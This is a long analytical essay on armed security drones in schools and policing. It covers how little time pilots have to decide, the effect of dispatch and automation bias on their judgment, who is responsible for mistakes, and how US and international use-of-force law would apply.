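The pilot in Austin may be the last person who can stop a false alarm from hurting somebody. DroneXL praised the school drones for having a trained operator decide when to talk, spray and strike, because this keeps a person accountable for each action. But the pilot controls the decision only if he has time to look and judges for himself, instead of acting on a colleague's conclusion or a program's output.

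### Fifteen seconds

Campus Guardian Angel aims to stop an attacker within a minute of the alarm, and its drones fly at 30 to 50 mph indoors, according to Government Technology. The table breaks down that minute for a drone that starts 65 metres from the attacker. The company set the 5-, 15- and 60-second marks, and the other figures are assumptions.

| Stage | Seconds | Time since the alarm |
|---|---|---|
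| The team receives the alert, opens the map and picks a drone | 5 | 5 |
| The box opens and the drone takes off | 2 | 7 |
| The drone flies 65 metres at 30 mph | 5 | 12 |
| The pilot searches for the person and identifies him | 3 | 15 |
| The pilot orders him to drop the gun and waits | 5 | 20 |
| The pilot judges whether he is obeying and whether to use force | 20 | 40 |
| The drone sprays or rams him until he stops | 20 | 60 |

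If the person is not shooting, the pilot has more than 20 seconds to look at him, which is often enough to notice that what looks like a gun is a phone. If someone is shooting, the company's pilots skip the warning, and someone could be killed during each extra second the pilot spends looking. The pilot would then have the three seconds of searching and perhaps one or two more, which is enough to recognise a man firing a rifle down a corridor but very little time to tell an attacker from a plain-clothes deputy firing back.

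Delays at the start reduce the time for searching. A flight of 120 metres at 30 mph takes nine seconds, so the drone would arrive after 16 seconds, before the pilot had searched for anyone. Alerts from several classrooms would add to the delay. A pilot under pressure to meet the target could make up time only by flying faster or searching less. Community Impact reported that Justin Marston has also given a looser target of reaching the intruder in under a minute. For alarms in which nobody has heard a shot, a school could write the looser target into its contract.

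The operator's control also depends on the connection. DroneXL warns that any link can lag, drop or be jammed. If the picture and the pilot's command together take a fifth of a second to travel, a drone flying at 50 mph covers 4.5 metres in that time. It could hit a student who steps out of a doorway within that distance, however quickly the pilot reacts.

### Several drones, several alarms

*GURU* (2026), a paper on supervising teams of machines, explains that US civil rules bar one person from flying more than one small drone at a time without a waiver. The Federal Aviation Administration has already authorised pilots in one security programme to oversee several drones, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. ASIS says the pilots' job increasingly resembles that of "a security specialist and air traffic controller".

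Engineers use a measure called fan-out to estimate how many drones one person can handle. *FleetScape* (2026), a paper on a system for supervising drone fleets, explains that fan-out compares how long a drone can keep working to how long the operator must spend on it. If ten seconds of attention keep a camera drone usefully occupied for a minute, one person can manage about six. An operator can manage only one armed drone when it is facing someone, because it needs attention the whole time.

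A sudden increase in the number of drones also makes supervision harder. In Hunt, Landowska and colleagues' *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026), 34 people watched seven-second clips of between 4 and 24 simulated drones. One drone vanished during each clip, and the participants had to report its colour. Adding two or four drones between clips made little difference to accuracy, but adding eight or more lowered it, and some people said that large jumps made them feel panicked. Spotting a missing dot is far easier than judging whether a teenager is surrendering, but the experiment suggests that a control room should avoid suddenly giving one person many video feeds, as a large alarm could.

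Campus Guardian Angel planned four response teams for Texas. Bill King told Government Technology that they could protect every school in the state, because he could find no evidence that Texas had ever come close to four attacks at once. But the teams would also have to respond to false alarms. Suppose they covered 9,000 schools, roughly the number of public schools in Texas, and each school sent one mistaken report a year at a random moment during its 1,260 school hours. If each report took 20 minutes to resolve, all four teams would be busy about 14% of the time, according to the standard formula for telephone exchanges. If each took five minutes, the figure would be 0.3%.

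King says the company will add teams as necessary. Staff could also leave a false alarm to deal with a real one, but only if they already knew which was real. A company with too few staff for simultaneous alarms might ask one pilot to watch two schools, and a school board would have no way of knowing unless its contract set a minimum number of staff for each alarm.

### What the pilot has heard beforehand

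Police officers usually arrive at a scene with expectations, because a dispatcher has told them what to look for. Paul Taylor, a criminologist at the University of Colorado Denver, tested how much this matters in *Dispatch Priming and the Police Decision to Use Deadly Force* (2019) by putting 306 working officers through a firearms simulator. They all heard a call about a possible trespasser, then faced a man on a large screen who matched the description and quickly pulled a phone from his pocket.

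Taylor randomly varied the information that officers received before they saw the man. Of those who heard only the original call, 28% mistakenly shot him. Of those who were also wrongly told that he "appeared to be holding a gun", 62% did. When the update correctly said he appeared to be talking on a phone, only 6% fired, according to *Police shootings linked to inaccurate dispatch information* (2020), the university's summary.

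*Implicit Attitudes, Explicit Attitudes, and Priming*, Forepaugh's simulator study at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, found that the threat described in the dispatch message mattered more to the decision than the suspect's race. Gillooly's research on real police work, quoted by the Council on Criminal Justice (2024), found that officers at the scene of mental health or public assault calls were about 42 percentage points more likely to rate a call as high priority if the dispatch centre had done so. That figure doesn't show how many of the calls really were urgent. But a mistaken expectation can be fatal. In 2014 police in Cleveland answered a report of a male pointing a gun at people, and an officer shot Tamir Rice, a 12-year-old with an airsoft pistol, within seconds of arriving.

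A school pilot would receive a stronger message than Taylor's officers did. The alarm means somebody has reported an imminent threat to life. A colleague then tracks the supposed attacker, and a commander directs the pilot towards him. If a camera system raised the alarm, the team may also have the suspect's picture. By the time the pilot sees the boy, several people may have called him the gunman, all because of the same mistaken alert.

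The team could use the same effect to prevent mistakes. If the person talking to teachers learned that the "rifle" was a clarinet, a few words to the pilot might help as much as the phone message did in Taylor's experiment. The team needs a rule that doubts go to the pilot immediately, so that they reach him before he fires.

### Deference to software

People can also rely too much on advice from a machine. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how well 9,000 adults in nine countries could tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones. Participants had seven or ten seconds for each picture. They then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, that was correct or incorrect at random. They changed their answer 23% of the time.

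That figure is weak evidence of blind trust. In the practice rounds, which had no time limit, participants got only 53% of the answers right, close to chance, so many of them had good reason to take advice. The differences by experience are more useful. People with very little background in AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. A short introductory course might therefore make operators more willing to follow the software without making them better at noticing its mistakes.

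Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. When the AI was wrong and participants could have seen this for themselves, cadets followed its advice an estimated 8% of the time, compared with 18% for 702 members of the public of similar age and education, after adjusting for skill at the task and other differences. Military training may explain the gap, but the study cannot isolate its effect because the cadets took the test three years after the public did, when AI was more familiar.

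Both groups rejected correct advice about equally often, an error known as algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues give a deadly example from 1988, when the combat system of the USS Vincennes correctly identified an aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew did not accept the identification and shot the plane down. If a school's software correctly reported that a student was holding a phone, a pilot who distrusted the software could make the same kind of mistake.

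These experiments may understate how much a drone pilot would defer to software. Participants gave their own answer before they saw the advice, whereas a pilot hears the alarm before looking at the person.

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviews 41 policy documents and the research on whether people can do what such policies require. Green concluded that people cannot reliably protect others from an algorithm's mistakes, because they follow bad recommendations and overrule good ones. Explaining how the software reached its answer doesn't reliably help, and can make people trust wrong answers more. In one example, London police judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were.

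Much of Green's evidence concerns predictions that nobody can check by looking, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. A pilot, however, can look at a person's hands, and the drone operator in Chula Vista recognised a cigarette lighter. Reviewers in Baltimore County cancelled the alert about the bag of crisps within two minutes. Green's conclusion is therefore most worrying when the picture is blurred or the pilot has no time to study it, because the pilot then has little to go on besides the software's label.

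Even when people can check for themselves, they often do it poorly. In Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues' *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised an AI agent that wrote computer code. They missed planted mistakes in 43 of 71 tasks, though they could have found them by reading or testing the code. In 34 of those 43 tasks, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five, so an operator's stated confidence is little evidence that he is right.

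Participants who were beginners at programming caught 17% of the mistakes and advanced programmers caught 57%, while experience with AI agents made no difference. If this carries over to drones, a pilot's racing skills would help him reach the corridor but not judge the person in it. The company's former police officers and emergency dispatchers may be better prepared for that judgement, though nobody has tested either group.

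*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people cannot reliably catch an agent's errors by reviewing its output, so they need to supervise it while it works. The school pilot already does this, because he flies the drone himself and sees the corridor on the way. But CJTTEC's overview of police drone programmes includes a type in which an external sensor triggers the drone to launch and fly to the incident by itself. If an operator took control only after such a drone had found a suspect, he would decide whether to fire but know little about how the drone had reached the suspect.

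Evidence from real work is scarce. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most experiments on overseeing AI use artificial tasks. No one in the studies above operated an armed drone.

### Patience and indifference

Axon and Campus Guardian Angel argue that a pilot who is in no danger can be patient. But in Taylor's simulator experiment, officers' errors followed the information they had received, whereas others had suggested that officers always put their own safety first when unsure. A safe pilot with bad information might therefore still attack the wrong person. The simulator couldn't hurt anyone, however, so it may have missed much of the fear officers feel on the street.

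Distance could help more by giving operators time. Taylor wants officers to use tactics that let them assess a situation before deciding, and a drone can hover while its pilot looks again. This helps when the person being watched is standing still, but the 15-second target pressures pilots to give up some of that time.

The opposing view is that working through a screen dulls the operator's sense of responsibility. Green cites research showing that automation can weaken people's sense of control, responsibility and moral agency. But that research concerns automation rather than distance, and a pilot who steers by hand from a thousand miles away may feel more responsible than an officer standing next to a machine that aims itself. If so, opponents should worry more about how much of the work software does than about how far away the pilot is.

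Critics also worry about what the pilot can't see. The Washington Times reported that Laura Carno, who trains teachers to use guns, doubted that the company could pilot its drones well from a control centre "many states away". *FleetScape* explains that operators find it hard to combine separate camera feeds and maps into one picture of a place. A school's own cameras could show the pilot bystanders outside the drone's view, but somebody would have to notice them and tell him, whereas an officer in the corridor might hear a child behind him.

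Both sides draw heavily on experience with military drones. The company's experience is partly military too, since King says he carried out Predator drone strikes during his 32 years as a Navy SEAL. But military crews often watch a person for hours before they fire, and their weapons are meant to kill, so their experience reveals little about a pilot who has a few seconds to decide whether to use pepper gel. Some crew members have described lasting distress after strikes, which suggests that a screen doesn't remove all feeling, but it doesn't show that they decided carefully.

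A direct test would be fairly cheap. Researchers could repeat Taylor's scenario with actors, give every participant a pepper spray trigger, and randomly decide who stands in the corridor and who watches through a drone's camera. With 100 people in each group, they would have about an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mistaken sprays from 28% to 12%. They should also measure how long each group waited and how many bystanders each noticed.

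### Who answers for a mistake

Reports differ on who decides to use force in the school system. DroneXL says that the operator makes every such decision. Facilities Dive says that a company commander uploads the map, issues the flight plan and "makes decisions on engagement", while pilots fly the drones. Both accounts could be true if the commander authorises force and the pilot chooses the moment. But if the commander orders a spray and the pilot obeys, the pilot may release it without exercising any judgment.

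Green warns that policies requiring human oversight shift blame from the leaders who choose a system to the workers who operate it. In Detroit, police arrested the wrong man after a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the software blamed the people who used it, and the police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work". Green points out that the chief himself had said the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers should have investigated properly, but they had not chosen to make such an unreliable tool part of their job.

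Suppose a detector mistakes a student's phone for a gun, software plots the quickest route to the student, the commander orders force and the drone pilot sprays the student. Everyone involved could blame someone else. A school district could avoid this by deciding in advance who is responsible for preventing each kind of mistake.

| Mistake | Who could best have prevented it |
|---|---|
| The detector reports a phone as a gun | The software's maker, and the district that accepted its error rate |
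| Software routes the drone to the wrong corridor | The company that chose the software, and the commander who issued the flight plan |
| A colleague loses sight of the attacker and points out another student | That colleague, and the company that trained him |
| The commander orders force against someone who has surrendered | The commander, and the pilot if he could see the surrender |
| One pilot has too many drones to watch | The company that set the staffing |

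More than one person can be fully responsible for the same mistake. If a pilot sprays a boy with raised hands on a commander's order, the pilot should still be blamed, and so should the commander, even though he never touched the controls. This is fair only if the pilot has a real right to refuse an order, with no penalty if his refusal turns out to be wrong.

Distance makes responsibility harder to enforce. A school board in Florida cannot discipline a contractor in Texas, although it can cancel the company's contract. The board also knows little about his judgement. A federal drone certificate shows that he can fly, but ASIS International advises employers to look beyond it and ask when a pilot last had to make a judgement call in mid-flight. A board could reasonably ask the company the same question about every pilot who might fly a drone in its school.

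### Changes that might make control real

A slower default would help whenever nobody is shooting. The drone could stop several metres away and wait until the pilot had a reason to approach. Taylor's results support giving people more time when they may have bad information. In the coding study by Dissanayake and colleagues, people who caught a hidden mistake spent 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who missed it, though some of the extra time probably went on fixing the mistake. The company should also stop judging pilots mainly by how fast they arrive, because a pilot who expects criticism for being slow has a reason not to check again.

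A second person can catch the first person's mistakes only if he doesn't make the same ones. If each misses one mistaken target in five and their errors are unrelated, both will miss only one in 25. If both have heard that there is a gunman, the second may catch almost none of the first's mistakes, and letting him block firing would mostly add delay. He would be more useful if he had to watch the live video and say what was in the person's hand before hearing the alert. Green reports that people work better with algorithms when they make a preliminary decision before seeing the algorithm's suggestion, which is some evidence for this arrangement.

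The pilot could also state his reason aloud before he fires. "Rifle, shooting at students" takes about two seconds to say, and a recording would show what he believed at the time. Some public agencies already require written reasons and a supervisor's approval, but only when staff overrule an algorithm. Green wants researchers to test whether that requirement works. A pilot should have to give a reason for using force but never for holding back, because having to justify restraint will make it easier to fire. Nobody has tested whether giving a reason aloud reduces mistaken force, but a pilot who cannot name what he sees will at least know that he needs to look again.

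Drills with false alarms have somewhat better support. Participants in the coding study caught 50% of hidden mistakes on the task immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those numbers are small, but a reminder seems to wear off quickly, so training twice a year would probably not be enough. Green also notes that training reduces people's tendency to defer to machines but does not eliminate it. The company should therefore mix unannounced false alarms into pilots' regular practice.

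The drills should also include real attackers, since a pilot who sees only false alarms might come to doubt every alarm. Many drills are needed. If a pilot sprays nobody by mistake in 20 drills, his true error rate could still be as high as one in seven, at 95% confidence. It would take about 60 drills without a mistake to bring that limit down to one in 20.

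## What the law on police use of force requires

Judges in the United States assess each police use of force on its own facts, mostly under the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable seizures. A pilot who completed 60 drills without a mistake could therefore still break the law the first time he sprayed someone in a real incident. Judges developed these rules in cases about officers who were there in person.

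### How courts judge force

The main test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Graham v. Connor* (1989). Dethorne Graham, a diabetic man in Charlotte, North Carolina, felt an insulin reaction coming on and went into a shop for orange juice, but hurried out when he saw the queue. A police officer found this suspicious and stopped the car he was in. Other officers handcuffed Graham, ignored his friend's pleas to get him some sugar and threw him headfirst into a police car. Graham, who had done nothing wrong in the shop, suffered a broken foot.

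The justices did not decide whether that force was excessive, but they told lower courts how to decide. A court must weigh the harm to the person against the government's reasons for using force, looking in particular at:

- how serious the suspected crime is;
- whether the person poses an immediate threat to the safety of the officers or others;
- whether he is actively resisting arrest or trying to escape.

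The test covers all force used to seize someone, deadly or not, so it applies to Tasers and pepper gel. According to FLETC's *Part II*, legal training material from the federal police academies, the immediate threat is generally the most important factor.

Judges consider what a reasonable officer on the scene would have seen, without hindsight, and allow for the "split-second judgments" police often have to make. Force based on a reasonable mistake can therefore be lawful. If a pilot sprayed a student whose phone looked like a pistol, the student could lose in court even if everyone later agreed that he had been harmless. Whether the officer acted from malice or good intentions does not affect whether the force was lawful.

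The U.S. Supreme Court set a stricter rule for deadly force in *Tennessee v. Garner* (1985). A Memphis officer answering a burglary call in 1974 shot Edward Garner, a teenager who was climbing a fence to get away. The officer was reasonably sure Garner was unarmed, but Tennessee law let him shoot anyway. The Court held that police may use deadly force to prevent an escape only if it is necessary and they have probable cause to believe the person poses a significant threat of death or serious injury to the officer or others. Police must also give a warning where feasible.

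Courts are unlikely to treat pepper gel or a Taser as deadly force, but they might do so for a drone that hits someone in the head at 60 mph. A pilot could lawfully ram a gunman with the drone while he was firing at students, because the threat to others would be extreme, and a court would probably accept that there was no time for a warning. Ramming a boy who had pulled a knife but was standing still would be much harder to defend.

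In *Garner*, Tennessee relied on an old common-law rule that allowed officers to kill any fleeing felon. The U.S. Supreme Court answered that the rule dated from a time when an officer could kill almost only in a hand-to-hand struggle, at risk to himself, and that handguns had made its consequences harsher by allowing officers to kill from a distance. This was one of several reasons for the decision and it concerned killing, so it doesn't decide a case about pepper gel. But a lawyer for someone whom police had shocked from a drone could cite it, because the Court refused to keep an old rule about force after a new weapon had reduced the danger to officers.

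Until 2025, some courts looked only at the moment when an officer felt threatened. Roberto Felix, an officer near Houston, stopped Ashtian Barnes in 2016 over unpaid tolls. When Barnes began to drive off, Felix jumped onto the sill of the car door and, two seconds later, fired the first of the two shots that killed him. The lower courts considered only those two seconds, when Felix was clinging to a moving car, and ruled for him. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected that approach in *Barnes v. Felix* (2025). A court must consider everything relevant leading up to the shooting that the officer knew about at the time.

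Under this wider view, a drone pilot's mistaken use of spray would look more reasonable if a colleague had told him there was a gunman, and less reasonable if the drone had already hovered for five minutes while the man did nothing.

The justices did not decide whether it counts against an officer that he helped create the danger, as Felix may have done by jumping onto the car. Drones could easily raise that question. If a drone dives at a man with a knife and he lashes out in fright near a passer-by, the pilot will argue that the threat was real, and the man's lawyer will argue that the drone caused it.

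### When a Taser is too much force

Appeals courts have ruled on Tasers many times, though they differ on the details. One of the best-known rulings is *Bryan v. MacPherson* (2010), from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for nine western states. In 2005 an officer in Coronado, California, stopped Carl Bryan for not wearing a seat belt. Bryan got out and threw a tantrum beside his car, but he was plainly unarmed, made no threats and stood 20 to 25 feet away. The officer shot him with a Taser dart. Bryan fell on his face, damaging his teeth, and needed emergency surgery to remove the dart.

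The judges called a Taser fired in this way an "intermediate, significant level of force" that the government's interest must justify, and they found its use on Bryan excessive. They also said police need not choose the least intrusive force available, but courts should consider whether police had feasible alternatives. A drone that can hover and keep talking gives police one more alternative.

The Ninth Circuit's *Ramsey v. City of Lake Havasu City* (2025) applied the same reasoning to the use of a Taser on Travis Ramsey, an autistic man, in an Arizona courtroom. Two officers were holding his arms and a third his neck, and he was almost sitting on the floor, when a fourth fired the Taser without warning. The judges concluded that a jury could find this excessive because Ramsey posed no immediate threat and had resisted only passively. The ruling is not a precedent, and judges at that stage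 of a case must view the evidence in the light most favourable to the person suing, but it shows how much an appeals court may expect of officers who are within arm's reach of someone.

The *Ramsey* judges also cited two of their own earlier cases in which a man's refusal to put down a knife did not by itself make him an immediate threat. In the more recent case, from December 2024, the man had no gun, was not fighting anyone, and had not attacked the officers or threatened to.

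### The officer who is not there

Police most often justify force by citing danger to an officer, but a drone pilot in another building faces no such danger. Friedman and colleagues, former Axon board members, wrote about the company's drone that the reasonableness standard considers the perspective of officers on the ground, who may fear for their safety. They concluded that police departments might have to rewrite their policies if a drone meant that no one had to be sent into danger.

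Isaacs and colleagues offer a way to decide which rules for police should carry over to robots. Rules that restrict the police, such as the warrant requirement, should generally apply to robots too, because an unlawful search does the same harm whether a person or a robot carries it out. Other rules give officers extra freedom because their work is dangerous, and that reason is much weaker when the officer is somewhere safe. Isaacs and colleagues note that shooting at a robot does not justify force in return, as shooting at human officers may.

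Suppose a caller reports a man with a knife in an empty car park at night, and police send a drone armed with a Taser. The man is pacing with the knife in his hand and ignores the pilot's orders to drop it. He has threatened nobody, and the nearest officer is several minutes away.

A shock would probably be excessive force under *Graham*, at least in the western states. The suspected crime is minor, if carrying the knife is a crime at all. The man is not running away, and ignoring an order is weak resistance. He cannot hurt the pilot, and nobody else is there to be hurt. The pilot does not need to make a split-second judgment, because the drone can stay out of reach until its battery runs low. If the man slashed at the drone, he could be charged with damaging police property, but that would be a poor reason to shock him.

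Now suppose a woman is loading shopping into her car ten metres from him, and nothing else has changed. If he ran, he could reach her in two or three seconds, and no officer is there to step between them. Her safety now matters because the *Graham* test covers threats to officers "or others". Her presence alone would probably not justify firing, since the knife cases require some sign of a threat and the pilot could use the loudspeaker to tell her to leave. But if the man turned and walked towards her with the knife, the pilot would have strong grounds to fire, even though the pilot was still safe.

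Police have a good reply to the first version of the example. A drone cannot handcuff anyone, so officers must eventually walk up to the man with the knife. They could argue that having the drone shock him just before they move in protects them, and a court might well agree. This argument applies only once officers are in position to arrest him, not while they are still driving to the scene.

In a school shooting, the fact that a drone's pilot is safe makes almost no legal difference, because the danger to students justifies force by itself. The pilot's safety matters far more in everyday policing, where often only the officer and the suspect are present. If courts followed this reasoning, police would find it harder to justify shocking a lone man from a drone than in person. Isaacs and colleagues want legislators to go further and consider letting police use robots for force only where this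 would replace deadly force.

Courts may not follow them. Judges would have to decide what "a reasonable officer on the scene" means for someone watching a screen, and they could ask what a reasonable pilot would have believed, while keeping the traditional deference to police. In *Barnes*, four justices joined a separate opinion that emphasized the danger of traffic stops. It noted, for example, that an officer who lets a fleeing driver go may never find him again. A drone that could follow the car would weaken that example, but the opinion also stresses the danger the driver poses to others on the road.

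### Whose belief counts when software decides

A machine has a camera image, a score and a threshold, but no beliefs that could be judged reasonable or unreasonable. A city could argue that this does not matter because the test ignores an officer's motives. On this argument, the force was lawful if the data would have led a reasonable officer to fire, even though no officer looked at the data.

*Barnes* refers to the facts "then known to the officer", but in this case no officer knew them. A judge would have to look for a human whose decision led to the force. If software picked out the person and a pilot then fired, that human would be the pilot. If a commander gave the order, the judge would also examine what he knew. If the machine fired under a standing instruction, the only human decision would be to write that instruction. Its writer could have had reasonable beliefs about armed people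 in general but none about this particular person. *Graham* requires attention to the facts of each case, so Heyns's moral argument that somebody must judge the individual also has some basis in American law.

In *Katko v. Briney* (1971), the Iowa Supreme Court upheld damages against a couple who had set up a shotgun in an empty farmhouse to fire at anyone who opened the bedroom door. The gun had badly injured a trespasser. The court relied on the principle that people may not do with a mechanical device what they could not lawfully do in person. The case was a private lawsuit under state law and the weapon was a shotgun, but a judge could easily apply the same principle to a standing instruction for a drone to spray anyone holding a gun.

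Isaacs and colleagues suggest treating a robot as the officer's agent, so that the officer is responsible for what he directs it to do. If the robot malfunctions, they would usually hold the manufacturer responsible. If it does the job in an unforeseen and harmful way, both the officer and the manufacturer might be liable. They would also make operators more liable as the robot's autonomy increases, to discourage police from handing over decisions they should supervise.

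Even a human who fires may be relying on someone else's alert. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Hensley* (1985) that officers may stop a person based on another department's bulletin if the issuer had reasonable suspicion. By similar reasoning, a pilot might be entitled to trust a colleague who reports a gunman, and the colleague would have to explain the report.

The pilot's knowledge of the detector's error rate should also matter. A reasonable pilot who knows that only one alert in several hundred is real would look again before spraying. If the company never told him this, his mistake is easier to excuse. The law therefore gives companies a reason to keep their pilots ignorant of the error rate, unless courts also hold the companies responsible for failing to train them.

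A bystander hit by accident could have a weaker legal claim than the person the pilot aimed at. In *Brower v. County of Inyo* (1989), the Supreme Court said that police seize someone only through "means intentionally applied". A pilot who sprays a student after mistaking him for the attacker has seized the student. If the pilot aims at the attacker and hits the student by accident, there may be no seizure. The student would then have to rely on state law or on a much more demanding constitutional test, which requires behaviour that shocks the conscience. It is unclear whether the student would have been seized if tracking software switched to him from the attacker, since nobody would have intended to hit him.

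### Why a person with a good case may still lose

Carl Bryan established that the officer had used excessive force but could not recover damages. The officer had qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless they have violated a "clearly established" right. The judges at first denied the officer immunity, then changed their minds because there was little case law on Tasers in 2005.

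Courts can require an earlier case to match very closely before they treat a right as clearly established. Isaacs and colleagues describe a man who sued after police released a dog on him while he sat with his arms raised. An earlier ruling had barred police from doing this to someone who was lying down, but the court decided that the ruling did not clearly establish the rights of a man who was sitting.

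They expect robots to produce such novel facts constantly. The first pilot to shock someone from a drone could argue that every earlier case involved a handheld Taser. The plaintiff could answer that the shock is the same and that the pilot had less reason to fear for his safety. *Ramsey* offers some support for that answer, because the Ninth Circuit relied on earlier Taser rulings, including *Bryan*, to deny the officer immunity. But the *Bryan* ruling came too late to help the plaintiff in that case, and courts have not yet begun to develop the law on armed drones.

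A city cannot claim qualified immunity, but a person who sues one must show that its policy or custom caused the violation. The city can say that a human pilot ignored his training, but a standing instruction to fire is itself the policy. A police department that automated the decision to fire might therefore shift the risk of lawsuits from its officers to the city.

Isaacs and colleagues propose a compensation fund to help people who cannot win in court, modelled on the American programme for vaccine injuries. The companies that make police robots and the agencies that buy them would pay into it, and would pay more for products that had led to more successful claims. Immunity would not apply, because the injured person would claim from the fund instead of suing an officer. The fund would suit accidental injuries well, but it would do less for someone who wanted a court to declare that the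 police had acted unlawfully.

### Pilots who work for a company

The Fourth Amendment restricts only the government. According to a footnote in *Graham*, a seizure occurs only when "government actors" restrain someone. The pilots in Austin work for Campus Guardian Angel, so a student they sprayed by mistake would first have to show that the pilots were acting for the state.

Public funding alone would not make a private company a state actor. In *Rendell-Baker v. Kohn* (1982), the Supreme Court held that a private school did not act for the state when it dismissed staff, although nearly all its income was public. A contract to carry out the state's own duties is stronger evidence. In *West v. Atkins* (1988), the Court treated a private doctor as a state actor because a prison had hired him to provide the medical care it owed its inmates.

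A company that a public school district hires to subdue armed people looks more like the doctor. Its pilots respond to the school's alarms, use the school's cameras and guide the police to the attacker. Using force to protect the public is also a traditional job of the state. A court would probably treat the pilots as state actors, though none appears to have ruled on school drones. If a private school bought the system with its own money, the Constitution would probably not apply to the pilots.

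State actors who work for a company may also lack the qualified immunity that police officers have. In *Richardson v. McKnight* (1997), the Supreme Court denied it to guards at a private prison, partly because competition already gave the company reasons to do the job well. In *Filarsky v. Delia* (2012), the Court granted it to a private lawyer hired by a city for a single investigation. Campus Guardian Angel resembles the prison company more than the lawyer, since it sells a continuing service and supervises its own staff. An injured student might therefore have a better chance of winning damages from a company pilot than from a police officer who did the same thing.

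The student could also sue for battery or negligence under state law, whether or not the company counts as a government actor. The pilot would then rely on the ordinary right to defend other people, which generally requires a reasonable belief that they are in danger.

### The federal ban on armed drones

Section 363 of the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2018 prohibits anyone from operating a drone that is "equipped or armed with a dangerous weapon" unless the head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises it. The penalty is up to $25,000 for each violation. Police have no automatic exemption, and the section does not apply to ground robots.

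Congress worded this prohibition more narrowly than the ban on weaponising drones that Isaacs and colleagues describe. It borrowed the definition of a dangerous weapon from a criminal law about weapons in federal buildings. The definition covers anything that someone uses to cause death or serious bodily injury, or that is "readily capable" of causing either. The maker's intention is irrelevant, so calling a weapon less-lethal does not exempt it.

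A Taser could well fall within that definition. People have died after shocks, and someone who falls when shocked can fracture their skull. Axon could reply that serious harm from a single shock is rare, and that "readily capable" must mean more than capable in rare cases. Pepper gel is less likely to count, although it could seriously harm someone with asthma in a closed room. A drone that rams someone at 60 mph may be the most dangerous of the three, but if it carries nothing harmful, a lawyer could argue that it is not "equipped or armed" with anything.

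The ban in section 363 of the aviation law may not apply to the school drones if they are flown only indoors. The FAA's ordinary drone rules do not apply inside buildings, because the agency regulates the national airspace, and the company could argue that section 363 has the same limit. But the section does not mention airspace or the outdoors, and Congress could easily have included such a limit.

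The indoor argument no longer applies once a drone goes outside. To stop a gunman in the car park, as Marston says his pilots could have done at Uvalde, the company would need either FAA authorisation or a convincing argument that its drone carries no dangerous weapon. A school board should ask to see one or the other. Police drones that answer emergency calls fly outdoors, so arming them with Tasers would raise the same issue on every flight. FAA permission would not override state and city bans on certain police uses of drones.

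### What international law adds

International standards require more restraint than American courts do. The UN's *Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms* (1990) call on officers to use force only if non-violent means have failed or clearly will not work, which is the principle of necessity. Under American law, police need not choose the least intrusive option. If the pilot above the empty car park could keep waiting, a shock would fail the UN test.

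Force must also be proportionate. Even if a drone could stop a fleeing shoplifter only by ramming him, the harm would be too great for the offence. Precaution means that police should plan, train and equip themselves in advance so that they are less likely to need force. The 1990 principles encourage governments to develop weapons that incapacitate without killing, which supports the case for better Tasers. They also call for careful evaluation of those weapons, to reduce the danger to uninvolved people, and for prompt medical help for anyone hurt.

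The UN human rights office applied these ideas to particular weapons in its *Guidance on Less-Lethal Weapons in Law Enforcement* (2020). The guidance warns against using chemical irritants in closed spaces without adequate ventilation or a way out, and a school in lockdown could be such a space. Its tests of necessity, proportionality and precaution depend on the need for force and the harm it does, so a police department that followed the guidance would have to apply them to a remotely controlled weapon just as it does to a handheld one. An autonomous weapon could not easily satisfy these tests, because the guidance expects an official to judge whether force is needed and to account for it afterwards.

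The UN Human Rights Committee monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights. In the same year, it said in General Comment 37, on peaceful assembly, that police must never use fully autonomous weapons at an assembly if the weapons could apply lethal force without meaningful human intervention. This would not clearly cover a drone that sprays pepper gel, or any drone in a school.

European human rights law is most useful on the duties of the people who plan an operation and brief the pilot. *McCann and Others v. the United Kingdom* (1995) concerned three members of the Irish Republican Army whom British soldiers shot dead in Gibraltar, believing that they were about to set off a car bomb by remote control. The three had no weapons, no detonator and no bomb in the car. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that the soldiers honestly believed what their superiors had told them,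 and did not blame them for firing. But it found, by ten votes to nine, that the United Kingdom had violated the right to life, because the authorities had let the suspects enter Gibraltar, had not allowed for the possibility that their intelligence was wrong, and had passed it to the soldiers as fact.

The same thing could happen in a school if a detector reports that a student has a gun, a colleague calls the student a gunman, and a pilot reasonably believes this and rams the student. An American court might excuse the pilot and find nobody else liable. Under *McCann*, judges would also examine who chose the detector, how the team passed on the alert and whether anyone had planned for a false alarm. *McCann* concerned deadly force, so it applies most clearly to ramming.

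For lesser force, the court held in *Bouyid v. Belgium* (2015) that police violate the ban on degrading treatment if they use physical force that a person's own conduct has not made strictly necessary. It found that a slap in the face violated the ban. Shocking a man who was alone in a car park would be very hard to defend under that standard.

Only some of these rules bind anybody, and none binds everyone who might fly an armed drone.

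| Rule | Legal force | Whom it binds or advises |
|---|---|---|
| *Graham*, *Garner* and *Barnes* | Binding | Government bodies in the United States, and private companies acting for them |
| *Bryan* | Binding precedent | Federal trial courts in nine western states |
| *Ramsey* | Not a precedent | Shows how one panel of judges reasoned |
| Section 363 | Binding | Anyone who flies an armed drone, though perhaps not indoors |
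| UN treaty on civil and political rights | Binding | Countries that have joined it, including the United States, where people generally cannot sue under it |
| General Comment 37 | Advisory, but influential | Countries that have joined the treaty |
| UN Basic Principles and the 2020 guidance | Advisory | Governments and police everywhere |
| European Convention on Human Rights and the court's judgments | Binding | The 46 members of the Council of Europe |

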